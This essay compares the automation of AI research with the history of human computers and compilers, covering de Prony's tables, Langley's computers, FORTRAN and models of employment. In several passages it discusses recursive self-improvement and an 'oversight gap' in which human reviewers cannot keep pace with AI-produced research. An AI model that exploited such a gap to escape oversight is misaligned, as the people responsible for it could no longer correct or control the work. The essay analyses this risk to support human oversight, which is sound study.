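# What past automation of computing work suggests about automating AI research

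## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

AI companies now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. This description comes from the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026.

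Observers disagree about how to interpret this. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the subject for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports two views. The first is that the companies have entered the early stages of a loop in which AI improves AI. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, described such a loop in the 1960s and expected it to end in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that the loop could keep accelerating and make AI progress extremely fast. The second view is that AI is one more tool in work that humans direct, like a modern programming language in place of machine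 code, or a spreadsheet in place of paper accounts.

The comparison with programming languages draws on one of two precedents in the history of computing, and the two ended differently for the workers. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who carried out calculations by fixed rules. Electronic machines took over the calculating, and the occupation disappeared. Programmers at first wrote instructions for those machines in the machines' own codes. Then compilers, programs that translate a more readable language into machine instructions, took over that part of the work, and the number of programmers grew. People can therefore cite history to predict either that AI researchers will thrive or that they will disappear. Neither precedent settles much until we know which one AI research resembles, and in what respect.

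### What AI research consists of

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work of building and improving AI systems. Toner and colleagues count work that improves AI capabilities, including the design of better hardware. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, also count research on safety and security. The wider definition better suits a question about human control, because the people who test AI systems for danger are among the workers whose work may be automated.

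Chan and colleagues divide the work into four stages:

- **Choosing ideas.** Researchers decide what to investigate: a technique that might improve performance, say, or the cause of some odd behaviour in a model.
- **Designing experiments.** They turn the idea into something they can test, which means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data.
- **Running experiments.** For a small test this can be as simple as starting the program. A large training run occupies many machines at once, and someone has to watch for failures and step in.
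- **Analysing results.** They work out what happened and whether it supports the idea, which usually suggests the next experiment.

Every stage involves engineering, especially the middle two. The stages also overlap. A researcher testing a new model design may hit a bug, form a hypothesis about its cause and run a small experiment to check it, all within the larger experiment. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, found this pattern when he interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their working days. Six of them stressed that planning and forming hypotheses matter enormously to a project, but their accounts suggested that these take little dedicated time. They spend most of their time on engineering and debugging. One researcher expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a single fairly complex training method.

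The split between quick, decisive choices and slow engineering has held up, although eight interviews are a small sample and AI tools have changed a great deal since 2024. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes an AI that matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them at choosing goals. A machine can therefore do most of the hours of work in a research project without making the decisions the project depends on. Counting hours will make such a project look almost fully automated, even though people still make nearly all the decisions.

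### Tasks, jobs and degrees of automation

A job is a bundle of tasks, each a single activity such as finding a bug. At the leading AI companies, a research engineer's tasks typically include writing code for experiments, fixing bugs, watching training runs and building datasets, while a research scientist's include proposing hypotheses, interpreting surprising results and deciding which projects get computing power. The economist James Bessen (2016) defines automation as machines performing part or all of an occupational task, which reduces or eliminates the human labour the task requires. Whether a job survives the automation of one task depends on what else is in the bundle. Human computers did little besides calculate, so machines that could calculate left them almost nothing to do, whereas a research engineer who no longer watches training runs overnight still has code to write, bugs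 to fix and datasets to build.

The bundle can also change. Chan and colleagues expect that as AI does more of the research, people may shift towards checking that it designed and ran the experiments correctly. Toner and colleagues describe four models of automation, and in one of them human researchers keep finding new work that AI cannot yet do.

People use the word "automation" for at least three situations. An AI system may help with a task, as when it suggests code that a researcher checks and puts in place. It may automate the task, so that people no longer do it. Or it may automate the whole process of research, from choosing the question to acting on the answer, with no human contribution, which is full automation. Toner and colleagues deliberately don't separate help from replacement when they discuss the intermediate stages, because real research mixes the two. The difference matters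 for employment, since a task that needs a tenth of the human time it once did affects jobs quite differently from a task that needs none.

Success on many separate research tasks does not amount to automating the whole. Recent models can already write research code, build datasets and optimise a metric that someone else has chosen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether the same models could carry a project from start to finish by inventing a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. This is an early result, based on a comparison with only one human method.

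A machine may also be able to do work that people are still employed to do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls research "automatable" once AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. It adds that companies might keep employing people after that point, because new technology spreads slowly or regulation requires them to.

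### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a better successor, which in turn builds a better one, without human work. AISI and Anthropic both use the term in roughly this sense, and Anthropic wrote in June, "We are not there yet". Cunningham and colleagues found that some writers use it more loosely, for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include nearly every technology. Programmers have long used compilers to write better compilers, for example, but nobody thinks of that as a machine building its successor. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes fully autonomous self-improvement from weaker loops that still involve people, which are arguably already at work.

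Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why machines that can design better machines might not set off the explosion that I. J. Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or an input such as computing power or data may become a bottleneck, limiting the speed of the whole loop once the other parts are fast. They also show that AI progress could begin to speed itself up while people are still doing some of the research. Whether it does depends on how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of the research that produces the next gain. On their rough calibration, each additional point on a standard index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising.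 They stress that both numbers are very uncertain, but the calibration makes it easier to compare the two readings from the workshop. Both readings describe a feedback loop that includes people, but they disagree about how strong the loop is and how long people will remain part of it.

### How productivity and demand set employment

Employment in any kind of work obeys a simple identity:

people needed = human hours per unit of output × output demanded

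This gives hours of work, and dividing by the hours one person works gives the number of people. Automation lowers the first term. It may also raise the second, because people usually buy more when output is cheaper. Whether the number of jobs grows or shrinks depends on which term changes more.

The elasticity of demand, written ε, measures how strongly the amount people want rises when the price falls. Above 1, the amount rises by a larger proportion than the price falls. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, builds a simple model on this. Let A be the output of one hour of labour. Output is then A times labour, and if competition forces producers to pass on their savings, the price equals the wage divided by A. With the wage fixed, ten times the productivity means a tenth of the price. If ε is constant, demand grows in proportion to A^ε. Each unit needs only 1/A as many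 hours, so employment changes by a factor of A^ε ÷ A, or

A^(ε−1)

For a tenfold gain in productivity, the formula gives:

| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Output demanded | Human hours per unit | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | × 31.6 | × 0.1 | × 3.2 |
| 1 | × 10 | × 0.1 | unchanged |
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | × 0.1 | × 0.32 |

The same machine triples a workforce in one market and cuts it by two thirds in another. In American cotton weaving, employment first grew and later shrank as productivity rose. Over the nineteenth century, by Bessen's figures, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Leaving trade aside, the identity implies more than three times as many workers. Rising incomes also increased consumption, so falling prices don't explain the whole hundredfold rise. Later, when people already had most of the cloth they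 wanted, demand responded less and less to falling prices, and further gains in productivity reduced employment. ε can therefore change over time for the same product, and a workforce that has grown through several rounds of automation can still shrink in the next.

The formula is hard to apply to AI research because an AI company is largely its own customer for research, so there is no market price to show how much more it would want if research were cheaper. There are hints that it would want more. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that together cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, and the company presents it as work that would not otherwise have been done. Demand for work therefore grew, but AI did nearly all of the additional work.

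Pay is also only part of the cost of research, because experiments use large amounts of computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that pay makes up 30% of a project's cost and computing 70%. If researchers become ten times as productive, the pay component falls to 3% of the original total, and the project costs 73% of what it did before. With ε = 1.5, the company would then want about 1.6 times as much research, at a tenth of the human hours per project. Employment would fall to about 0.16 times its old level, whereas the simple formula gives an increase to 3.2 times.

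And the formula fails altogether once human hours per unit reach zero. Output per hour of human labour is then infinite, so for any ε above 1 the formula would predict unlimited employment. The identity still holds, because zero hours multiplied by any demand, however large, gives zero people. Bessen explicitly sets aside complete automation, arguing that it is rare. That seems fair for occupations in general, but complete automation matters a great deal here because the human computers are one of the two precedents and several AI companies have stated that full automation is their aim.

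### Jobs, work and control

People who say that AI is just another compiler tend to merge three questions: how many people will have jobs in AI research, what those people will do, and whether they will control the result. The comparison seems to answer all three at once because the answers were reassuring for programmers. Their numbers grew, and their work moved to a higher level of abstraction. Chan and colleagues observe that higher-level languages also let them write more complex software that still behaved roughly as they intended.

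When the human computers lost their jobs, the scientists and engineers who had ordered the calculations still decided what to calculate and what to do with the results. In AI research, people could instead keep their jobs but lose control of the work. A company might keep all its researchers, move them to reviewing what AI produces, and find that the output arrives faster than they can read it. Anthropic says human review of code has already become a bottleneck there. If AI systems come to build their own successors, it expects people to move most of their effort to oversight and verification.

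Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding how the research is being done and using that understanding to steer it. The oversight gap is their term for the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. A reviewer who approves changes without understanding them still has a job but isn't providing oversight. The number of researchers still affects control, because fewer researchers means fewer people available to check the work. It could also leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people with few outside checks. Those people might direct their AI systems well while everyone else lost any say in the decisions.

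Some of this is already visible in small ways. In staff comments that Anthropic published in June, one employee said of the days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

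## Human computers and the machines that replaced them

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing explained what a digital computer was by comparing it with a human one, who follows fixed rules and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". That description fits some human computers well, but others devised their own methods, edited handbooks and co-authored research reports. Most of the known success stories are about people like them.

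### De Prony's logarithm factory

In the early 1790s, France's revolutionary government was introducing the metric system. Under the reform, a right angle would have 100 parts instead of 90 degrees, which made the existing trigonometric tables useless. The engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to produce new ones, along with tables of logarithms, which let people multiply large numbers by adding. He recalled in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables* that he could not have hoped to live long enough to finish with the old methods. Then he came across Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, in which each worker does one small part of the job, and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way.

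He divided his staff into three tiers. Four or five accomplished mathematicians worked out the formulas and a few fundamental numbers. Below them, seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into starting values. The people in the bottom tier, by far the largest, needed to know only how to add, subtract and write legibly.

What made this possible was the method of differences. It is easiest to see with a table of squares, an example that the English mathematician Charles Babbage used in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832). A mathematician in the top tier notes that (x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1. The gap between one square and the next, called the first difference, therefore grows by exactly 2 each time, and that constant 2 is the second difference. A calculator in the middle tier puts x = 50 into the formulas and gets the first line of a sheet. From there on, addition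 is enough:

| x | x² | First difference | Second difference | Who fills in the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2500 | 101 | 2 | Middle tier, from the formulas |
| 51 | 2500 + 101 = 2601 | 101 + 2 = 103 | 2 | Bottom tier, by adding |
| 52 | 2601 + 103 = 2704 | 103 + 2 = 105 | 2 | Bottom tier, by adding |
| 53 | 2704 + 105 = 2809 | 105 + 2 = 107 | 2 | Bottom tier, by adding |
| 54 | 2809 + 107 = 2916 | 107 + 2 = 109 | 2 | Bottom tier, by adding |
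| 55 | 2916 + 109 = 3025 | 109 + 2 = 111 | 2 | Bottom tier, by adding |

Nobody in the bottom tier multiplies anything or needs to know that the numbers are squares.

Logarithms are harder, because their differences never become exactly constant. But over a short stretch, the fifth difference changes so little that a computer can treat it as constant, as long as someone supplies fresh starting values before the inaccuracy builds up. The middle tier filled in the first line of each of de Prony's 100-line sheets, and the bottom tier filled in the other 99. With five columns of differences, each new logarithm takes about five additions, so the 900 to 1,000 additions and subtractions that de Prony reported for a day's work would yield nearly 200 logarithms. That agrees with a letter in which one of the computers, Louis Saget, asked for a raise on the grounds that he calculated 200 a day. De Prony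 estimated that at most 1% of the roughly 2.3 million numbers in the tables came from the formulas, and that the bottom tier produced the rest.

Prony seems to have exaggerated the size of his workforce. He put the bottom tier at seventy or eighty people in 1824 and later gave even higher figures. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, examined the pay records and concluded that there were probably never more than 20 or 25 computers. Roegel's rough arithmetic supports this. Calculating 400,000 values twice, at 100 correct values per person per day, takes 8,000 days of work, which 16 people could do in 500 days.

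De Prony also noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors tended to come from the people he considered least intelligent. Babbage went a step further and proposed a machine for the bottom tier's work, with people employed only to copy down its results, but he never completed one that could do the job. The historian Lorraine Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, argues that the middle tier deserves more attention than it usually gets, because its members broke complicated mathematics into steps simple enough for anyone, and eventually for a machine. She sees this work as a rehearsal for computer programming. Babbage's machine would have left the upper two tiers' work to people, whereas an AI system that turns a researcher's idea into a working experiment is doing the middle tier's work.

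### Calculating machines that needed more people

Mechanical calculators came into wide use from the 1870s, but for decades they did not replace human computers. Daston thinks they may even have increased the number of people doing the work. Her best-documented case is the British *Nautical Almanac*, an annual book of astronomical tables for navigators, whose office brought in machines around 1930.

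Until then the office had given much of its calculating to people outside it: retired staff and their relatives, clergymen and teachers, many of whom worked at home and earned good money. The machines were too expensive to leave the building, and their operators needed closer supervision. So the office replaced the home workers with cheaper staff, among them half a dozen unmarried women who had passed a competitive examination. (Civil service rules prohibited hiring married ones.)

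The new methods cost more at first. To calculate the Moon's positions on a rented punched-card machine, the office expected to spend £607, against £500 a year by the old methods. Operators would have to punch twelve million figures onto 300,000 cards. Another lunar calculation had previously been done by one man, who took four or five months to produce copy ready for the printer. Under the new system, six or seven people shared the work, following between 100 and 120 sets of instructions. Leslie Comrie, the superintendent, estimated that preparing work for the machines and their operators now made up 20 or 30% of the total work. Even so, the new methods ended up at least 20% cheaper than the old.

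The people who lost out here were replaced by lower-paid workers using machines. The office also needed much more planning than before. The new operators had to watch the machine and check its results continuously, and psychologists who tested French railway operators in 1931 concluded that nobody could keep up that level of attention for long without rest. This is a concern for any plan that relies on people to supervise machines all day, though reading an AI system's research is less repetitive than feeding an adding machine.

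### The Mathematical Tables Project

The Works Progress Administration (WPA), an American agency that created jobs for the unemployed during the Depression, started the Mathematical Tables Project in New York in 1938. It grew to about 450 human computers, making it the largest computing office of the period. Desk calculators were common by then, but according to *The Mathematical Tables Project*, a short history by the US National Security Agency, the staff did most of the work with pencil and paper because the WPA wanted to employ as many people as possible.

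The physicist Arnold Lowan ran the project, and Gertrude Blanch led its mathematical work. Blanch had a doctorate in mathematics from Cornell but had been working as a bookkeeper for a hat store. She and about a dozen mathematicians searched the scientific literature for methods and converted them into worksheets that people with little mathematical training could follow. David Alan Grier, who wrote a history of human computing, describes this work in *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, an article for the Mathematical Association of America (MAA).

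Most of the computers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and just one or two people did division. Many did not understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive numbers in black pencil and negative ones in red. NIST's *Prehistory*, from the US standards agency that later absorbed part of the project, describes a sign on the wall with the rules for adding them: black plus black made black, red plus red made red, and anyone who had one of each handed the sheet to another group.

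These people fit Turing's definition almost perfectly, but most hand-computing offices before 1938 used well-educated assistants who could work independently, according to *The Math Tables Project of the Work Projects Administration* (Grier, 1998). During the Second World War, the computers often did not know what they were working on. Blanch became skilled at preparing secret calculations, removing the units and physical descriptions that might have let her staff guess the problem. Some of the work went to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. A few hundred people could thus carry out and check a calculation correctly without understanding enough to influence how it was used.

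### How they caught errors

The simplest check was to do every calculation twice. De Prony had two sets of computers work independently. In the eighteenth century, the *Nautical Almanac* sent each month's calculations to two people, the computer and the anti-computer, and a third, the comparer, looked for disagreements between their results.

Blanch found that repeating a calculation two or even three times was not enough, because people who use the same method on the same problem tend to make the same mistakes. So she also had her computers take the differences between successive entries in finished tables, then the differences of those differences, until they reached a set that should have been constant. If someone had copied the square of 53 as 2819 instead of 2809, the second differences in the short table above would be 2, 12, −18, 12 instead of 2, 2, 2, 2. The checker could see that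 there was an error, and roughly where, without recalculating any squares.

Other offices had similar tricks. Mary Clem, who worked at Iowa State's statistical laboratory and had only a high-school education, devised what she called zero checks, according to The Christian Science Monitor. These were sums that should come to zero if the preceding work was right.

Checking the differences does not catch errors in the starting values. If the middle tier had supplied 2510 as the first square instead of 2500, every later line would have been 10 too high, but the differences would still have been regular, so the bottom tier could not have found the mistake. Somebody had to recalculate the starting values from the formulas. On the Tables Project, the leaders kept the few adding machines for this sort of work and for verifying the results. The checks worked, and the NSA's history reports that users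 found few errors, if any, in the published tables.

Oversight of AI research would have to deal with mistakes of both kinds. A bug that spoils one run may show up as an odd number in a table of results, but a badly chosen measure of success can produce results that all look normal. Computing offices also knew in advance, from mathematics, what a correct table looked like, an advantage that AI companies mostly lack.

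### The computers at Langley

In 1935 the Langley laboratory in Virginia, the main research centre of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), set up a pool of five women to do calculations that its engineers had been doing themselves. A 1942 report credited the computers, who numbered 75 that year, with doing more in a morning than an engineer alone could finish in a day. By 1946 the computing department had trained about 400 women, according to *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012), a history published by NASA, NACA's successor. That figure includes any who had already left, though writers often give it as the number employed in 1946.

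The human computers did much more than add numbers. They read pressures off photographs of wind-tunnel instruments, calculated with slide rules and desk machines, and plotted the results, which the engineers used to plan the next test. Most had at least a bachelor's degree. They developed methods specific to aeronautics, and some co-authored research reports with engineers.

Their pay did not reflect this. NACA classed computers as "subprofessional" and started them at $1,440 a year in the 1940s. It often hired men with similar qualifications as junior engineers, a professional grade that started at $2,600. Langley still attracted women because they had few alternatives. Rowena Becker earned $550 a year as a teacher in North Carolina before she joined in 1942.

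In 1943 Langley opened a separate section for Black women, the West Area Computers, who did the same work but had to use segregated bathrooms and dining tables. The laboratory required them all to take a chemistry course before they started, including Miriam Mann, who already had a chemistry degree. It hired another Black woman for its chemistry division, then sent her to the West Area because the division did not employ Black people in that job.

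### Two decades of hand and machine together

Electronic computers began to replace these offices in the 1940s, but two of the best-known closures had other causes, so their dates are weak evidence of how fast machines displaced people. The Works Progress Administration shut down in 1943, and the Tables Project lost most of its staff before any general-purpose electronic computer was working. Langley's West Area unit closed in 1958 because NACA became NASA and abolished its segregated facilities.

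The machines arrived at Langley gradually. In 1947 the laboratory acquired a huge Bell computer that read data from punched tape and solved equations for flight near the speed of sound. A group headed by Sara Bullock programmed it. What remained of the Tables Project, a hand-computing office, became part of a government laboratory that built two early electronic machines, SEAC and SWAC. People from the project thus helped bring about the end of hand computing, which makes them a closer parallel to AI researchers than most displaced workers are.

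IBM began selling its first electronic computer for scientific work, the Model 701, in 1952. Kathleen Wicker hardly knew what a computer was when Langley assigned her to one of its first electronic machines in the mid-1950s. "I thought it was a woman," she recalled in an interview quoted in the National Women's History Museum's *Women and Computing*.

People took even longer to trust the machines. John Glenn, who in 1962 became the first American to orbit the Earth, relied on the mathematician Katherine Johnson to check the machine's calculations by hand. According to the Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer*, people still did not fully trust the machines in the mid-1960s. By then, though, the machines were doing nearly all the large calculations.

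Langley was still hiring people as computers in 1967, twenty years after the Bell machine arrived, but by then the job included programming. NASA's own accounts differ on when the role ended. McLennan and Gainer date it to the 1970s, while a NASA photograph caption puts it in the 1980s. The occupation eventually disappeared because machines took over all the calculating, but for many years before that, people with the title "computer" programmed the machines.

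### What became of the people

Nobody seems to have counted how many human computers found new work. The best figure for the Tables Project is that roughly 25 people moved to Washington in 1948 to form the new government computing laboratory. They were about one in eighteen of the project's peak staff, although most of the others had left by then, some of them to join the Navy's Hydrographic Office during the war. There is no record of what work the rest found, including nearly all the people who did only addition.

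Langley's computers are better documented, but the evidence over-represents those who stayed. The main study of their careers is an interview-based manuscript by Beverly Golemba. The catalogue of the *Beverly E. Golemba papers* lists 13 women, including several of the best known. The Human Computer Project, which set out to identify all the women who did this work for NACA and NASA, was still recovering names decades later. Someone who left in 1946 or 1955 to teach, to raise children or because there was too little work is much less likely to appear in either source.

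The human computers who moved into new work had usually started well above the bottom tier. Dorothy Vaughan joined Langley in 1943 and led the West Area Computers from 1949. She became a programmer in FORTRAN, an early language for scientific calculation, and stayed until 1971. Vera Huckel, one of the first computers at Langley, worked there for decades. Katherine Johnson spent only a few weeks in the West Area pool in 1953 before joining a flight research group, and later calculated trajectories for the first American crewed spaceflights. The six women who set up problems on ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, had also been human computers.

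Blanch had always been one of the planners, although her career is sometimes told as part of the same story. After the war she ran a computing office in Los Angeles, and she retired as a senior scientist at an Air Force laboratory in Ohio. The new machines required her skill at turning mathematics into simple steps. Her success is therefore weak evidence about the prospects of the 450 people who had filled in her worksheets.

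Sex and race limited who could follow these routes, even among people with the right training. McLennan and Gainer write that Langley's computers had few chances of promotion within their sections and had to find their own openings. Machines had opened the operating jobs to women, but in Britain Comrie's office also used them as an argument for keeping women out of management. It told the Admiralty in 1931 that women could well fill the grade of assistant, but that the two top posts should go to men, especially now that machines did most of the calculating.

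Black women at Langley faced both barriers. Vaughan became NASA's first Black woman manager, but she managed the segregated unit, which closed in 1958. Christine Darden, who joined as a computer in 1967 with a background in programming, went five years without a promotion before she got a transfer to engineering. Her first task there, according to The World's *These black women were the mathematicians behind American spaceflight* (2016), was to write a program for designing aircraft with a quieter sonic boom. Langley had created the computing pool in 1935 to relieve engineers of calculations, but by the time Darden became an engineer, engineers could write programs to do the calculations themselves.

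### Does NASA's growth settle the matter?

A common reply is that none of this did any harm overall, because computing created far more jobs than it destroyed. *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future*, an opinion essay in Scientific American, argues that jobs at NASA multiplied instead of disappearing, since the agency's programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists now "far outnumber" the human computers it employed in the 1960s.

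The essay gives no figures, but its claim about the totals may well be right, and the programming profession as a whole certainly grew enormously. However, the essay includes NASA's mathematicians, physicists and programmers only in the later total, although NASA already employed people in those occupations in the 1960s. To use invented numbers, suppose an agency had 400 human computers and 600 people in those other occupations, and now has no human computers and 1,500 people in the others. Comparing 1,500 with 400 makes it look as though employment almost quadrupled, but counting the same occupations at both dates gives a rise from 1,000 to 1,500.

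Even a like-for-like count would not show what happened to the human computers. If 100 of the 400 retrained and the agency recruited everyone else from universities, 300 people lost their occupation even though total employment rose by half. Programming replaced computing as an occupation, but the new jobs often went to other people. Similarly, if AI companies eventually employ many people to check AI systems, that would not mean today's researchers had moved into those jobs.

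In *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, an essay for the Computer History Museum, Weber (2021) takes the opposite view, describing the human computers as "made jobless" by electronic ones. He expects people to keep inventing new jobs as old ones disappear, but only if change is slow enough for the young to train for them. Change at Langley was slow enough for some. Darden started there twenty years after the Bell machine arrived, and she had already studied programming at college. A human computer who was in her forties when the machine arrived could have reached retirement by then.

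## Compilers and the spread of high-level programming languages

Some of the human computers who stayed in the field became programmers, and found that programming also involved a lot of clerical work. Starting in the 1950s, compilers automated most of that work, and programmers gradually stopped reading the instructions their machines ran. People who call AI "just another compiler" have this history in mind.

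### From cables to symbols

ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army and unveiled in 1946, had no programming language. Its programmers, including Betty Jean Jennings and Frances Bilas, plugged cables between its units and set switches by hand, so that when one unit finished its step, a pulse along a cable started the next. ENIAC could do about 5,000 additions a second, but setting up a new problem could take days.

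From 1948, stored-program machines held their instructions in memory as numbers. People could change the program by feeding in a new tape, but someone still had to write the numbers. On the IBM 704, a scientific computer of the mid-1950s, the instruction to load the contents of memory location 512 was 050000001000 in base 8. The 0500 at the start means "load", and the 1000 at the end is 512. Inserting a forgotten instruction near the start of a program moved everything after it by one place, and the programmer then had to correct every instruction that referred to something that had moved.

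An assembler is a program that fills in numeric instruction codes and memory addresses for the programmer. The programmer writes "CLA B" (clear and add B), and the assembler replaces CLA with 0500, chooses a location for B and fills it in wherever B appears. Cambridge University's EDSAC had a simple assembler in 1949. But each line produced only one machine instruction, so the programmer still had to plan every step.

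Programming was expensive before compilers. John Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalled that a computing centre in 1954 usually spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and that debugging took up between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If programmers and the computer cost the same and debugging takes half the computer's time, programming and debugging account for three quarters of the total cost. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, wrote that working out the general plan for solving a problem was often a small job compared with coding it. The AI researchers whom Owen interviewed in 2024 described a similar balance between planning and coding.

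### "Automatic programming"

Grace Hopper, a mathematician who worked on the UNIVAC computer at Remington Rand, wanted the machine to do the coding. Hopper (1952) observed in *The Education of a Computer* that writing programs was enjoyable at first but soon became "dull labor". With a compiler, she wrote, "the programmer may return to being a mathematician".

Her example was the function y = e^(−x²) sin cx. The mathematician first breaks it into five operations:

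- u = x²
- p = e^(−u)
- v = cx
- q = sin v
- y = pq

Hopper's first compiler, A-0, compiled programs in the ordinary sense of the word, by gathering existing material. For each operation, the mathematician looked up a short code in a catalogue (amc, for instance, meant multiplication by a constant) and wrote it down with the numbers of the input and output quantities. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics website, A-0 then found the matching ready-made routines on magnetic tape and copied them into the machine's main storage. It also adjusted the addresses so that the routines fitted together.

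Hopper expected this to reduce programming to "hours, rather than weeks" once the library of routines was large enough, though she reported no trials. She also described a more ambitious compiler that would take the formula for a function and work out the formulas for its derivatives. Differentiating a formula is mathematics, which the upper tiers would have done in de Prony's tables office, so even in 1952 she intended to automate more than clerical work.

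By 1954 she was her company's director of automatic programming, a phrase that people used in different ways. According to Backus, many programmers took it to mean little more than writing names instead of numbers for instructions and addresses. *Use of Automatic Programming* (Bauer, 1956) defined it as using the computer for "certain clerical tasks" that the programmer would otherwise do by hand. Some promoters talked as though their systems understood users almost as a person would. Backus recalled that anyone who looked closely usually found a clumsy, inefficient program that did clerical work and was full of exceptions. He thought the promoters' publicity was one reason programmers refused to take automatic programming seriously.

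### One formula in FORTRAN

Backus proposed FORTRAN (short for "formula translating system") to his manager at IBM in late 1953. *The Early Development of Programming Languages* (Knuth and Trabb Pardo, 1976) lists ten earlier efforts to design a high-level language, beginning with one by the German engineer Konrad Zuse in 1945. FORTRAN stood out for how much work the team put into making the compiled programs fast.

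One of the team's own examples is the formula for a root of the equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0. In FORTRAN it takes one line, in which ** means "to the power of" and SQRTF means "square root":

`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

The compiler turns this line into a series of machine instructions. The table below gives a simplified version in words, leaving out some steps that move numbers around inside the machine. The results are for A = 2, B = −10 and C = 8.

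| Machine instructions, in words | Result |
|---|---|
| Load B, divide by 2, store as T | −5 |
| Multiply T by T, store as S | 25 |
| Load A, multiply by C, store as P | 16 |
| Load S, subtract P | 9 |
| Jump to the square-root routine and return | 3 |
| Subtract T | 8 |
| Divide by A, store as ROOT | 4 |

Putting 4 back into the equation gives 32 − 40 + 8 = 0, so the answer is right. With A-0 the mathematician had to break the formula into steps. Here the compiler does that as well. It also saves the machine some work. B/2 appears twice in the formula, but the machine calculates it only once, and squares it with a single multiplication because the general routine for powers would take longer.

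Most of the compiler dealt with more routine matters, such as finding the right entry in a table of numbers. Suppose a table has 20 rows and the machine stores it column by column. The entry in row 3 of column 5 comes after four full columns, so it is in place 4 × 20 + 3 = 83. To find the entry in row 3 of column 6, a simple compiler would produce a program that multiplied again. A good programmer would notice that the next entry is always 20 places further on, and add 20 to get 103. The FORTRAN compiler detected many cases like this and replaced the multiplication with an addition, which is how de Prony's computers had avoided multiplying.

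Another part of the compiler estimated which sections of the program would run most often by simulating the program's flow, using random numbers to choose between branches. It then allocated the 704's three index registers, which held positions in tables, to suit those sections.

Backus recalled that the compiler often astonished the team by rearranging calculations in ways they would not have thought of as programmers. But someone could always explain a particular surprise, because one or two people had designed each part of the compiler and knew how it worked.

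### What Backus's team measured

The team aimed to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been. In 1957 Backus and colleagues described one programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program in four hours, using 47 FORTRAN statements. The 704 compiled them in six minutes into about 1,000 machine instructions. The first run gave wrong results, but the programmer studied them and traced the mistake to one statement, and the corrected program worked. He estimated that coding the job by hand would have taken three days, plus an unknown time to debug, and that the result would not have run appreciably faster.

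If a working day is eight hours, that is a sixfold saving in coding time. However, the figure relies on the programmer's guess at how long hand coding would have taken, since nobody coded the job by hand for comparison. Backus and colleagues warned that a single case chosen by a system's authors is seldom a good measure. This case also looks flattering, because it produced about 21 machine instructions per statement, whereas the early programs they surveyed ranged from about 4 to 20. They also put the saving in coding time at roughly 4 to 20 times.

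A year later, *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) gave better figures. The Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs for customers, had kept careful records of many jobs, some coded in symbolic machine language and others in FORTRAN. With FORTRAN, each debugged machine instruction cost about a quarter as much on average, and the compiled programs were about as long and as fast as hand-written ones. Each FORTRAN statement produced an average of seven machine instructions, a third of the ratio in the 1957 case.

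The jobs in the two groups differed, though, and the company may have used FORTRAN where it was most suitable. The saving on a whole project was also smaller than fourfold, because running the finished program cost as much as before. Programming and debugging usually made up between half and three quarters of the cost of solving a problem, so cutting that part to a quarter would reduce the total to between 44% and 63% of its old level.

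Some early FORTRAN users were doing AI research. John McCarthy at MIT was writing a chess program, and Herbert Gelernter and Nathaniel Rochester at IBM were writing a program to prove geometry theorems. Backus expected the geometry program to take 3,000 to 4,800 FORTRAN statements, which the compiler would turn into about 16,000 machine instructions. Some people on projects like these felt they could hardly have managed if they had also had to deal with machine code. AI researchers have therefore had automated help with their work almost since the field began.

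### Why programmers objected, and what changed their minds

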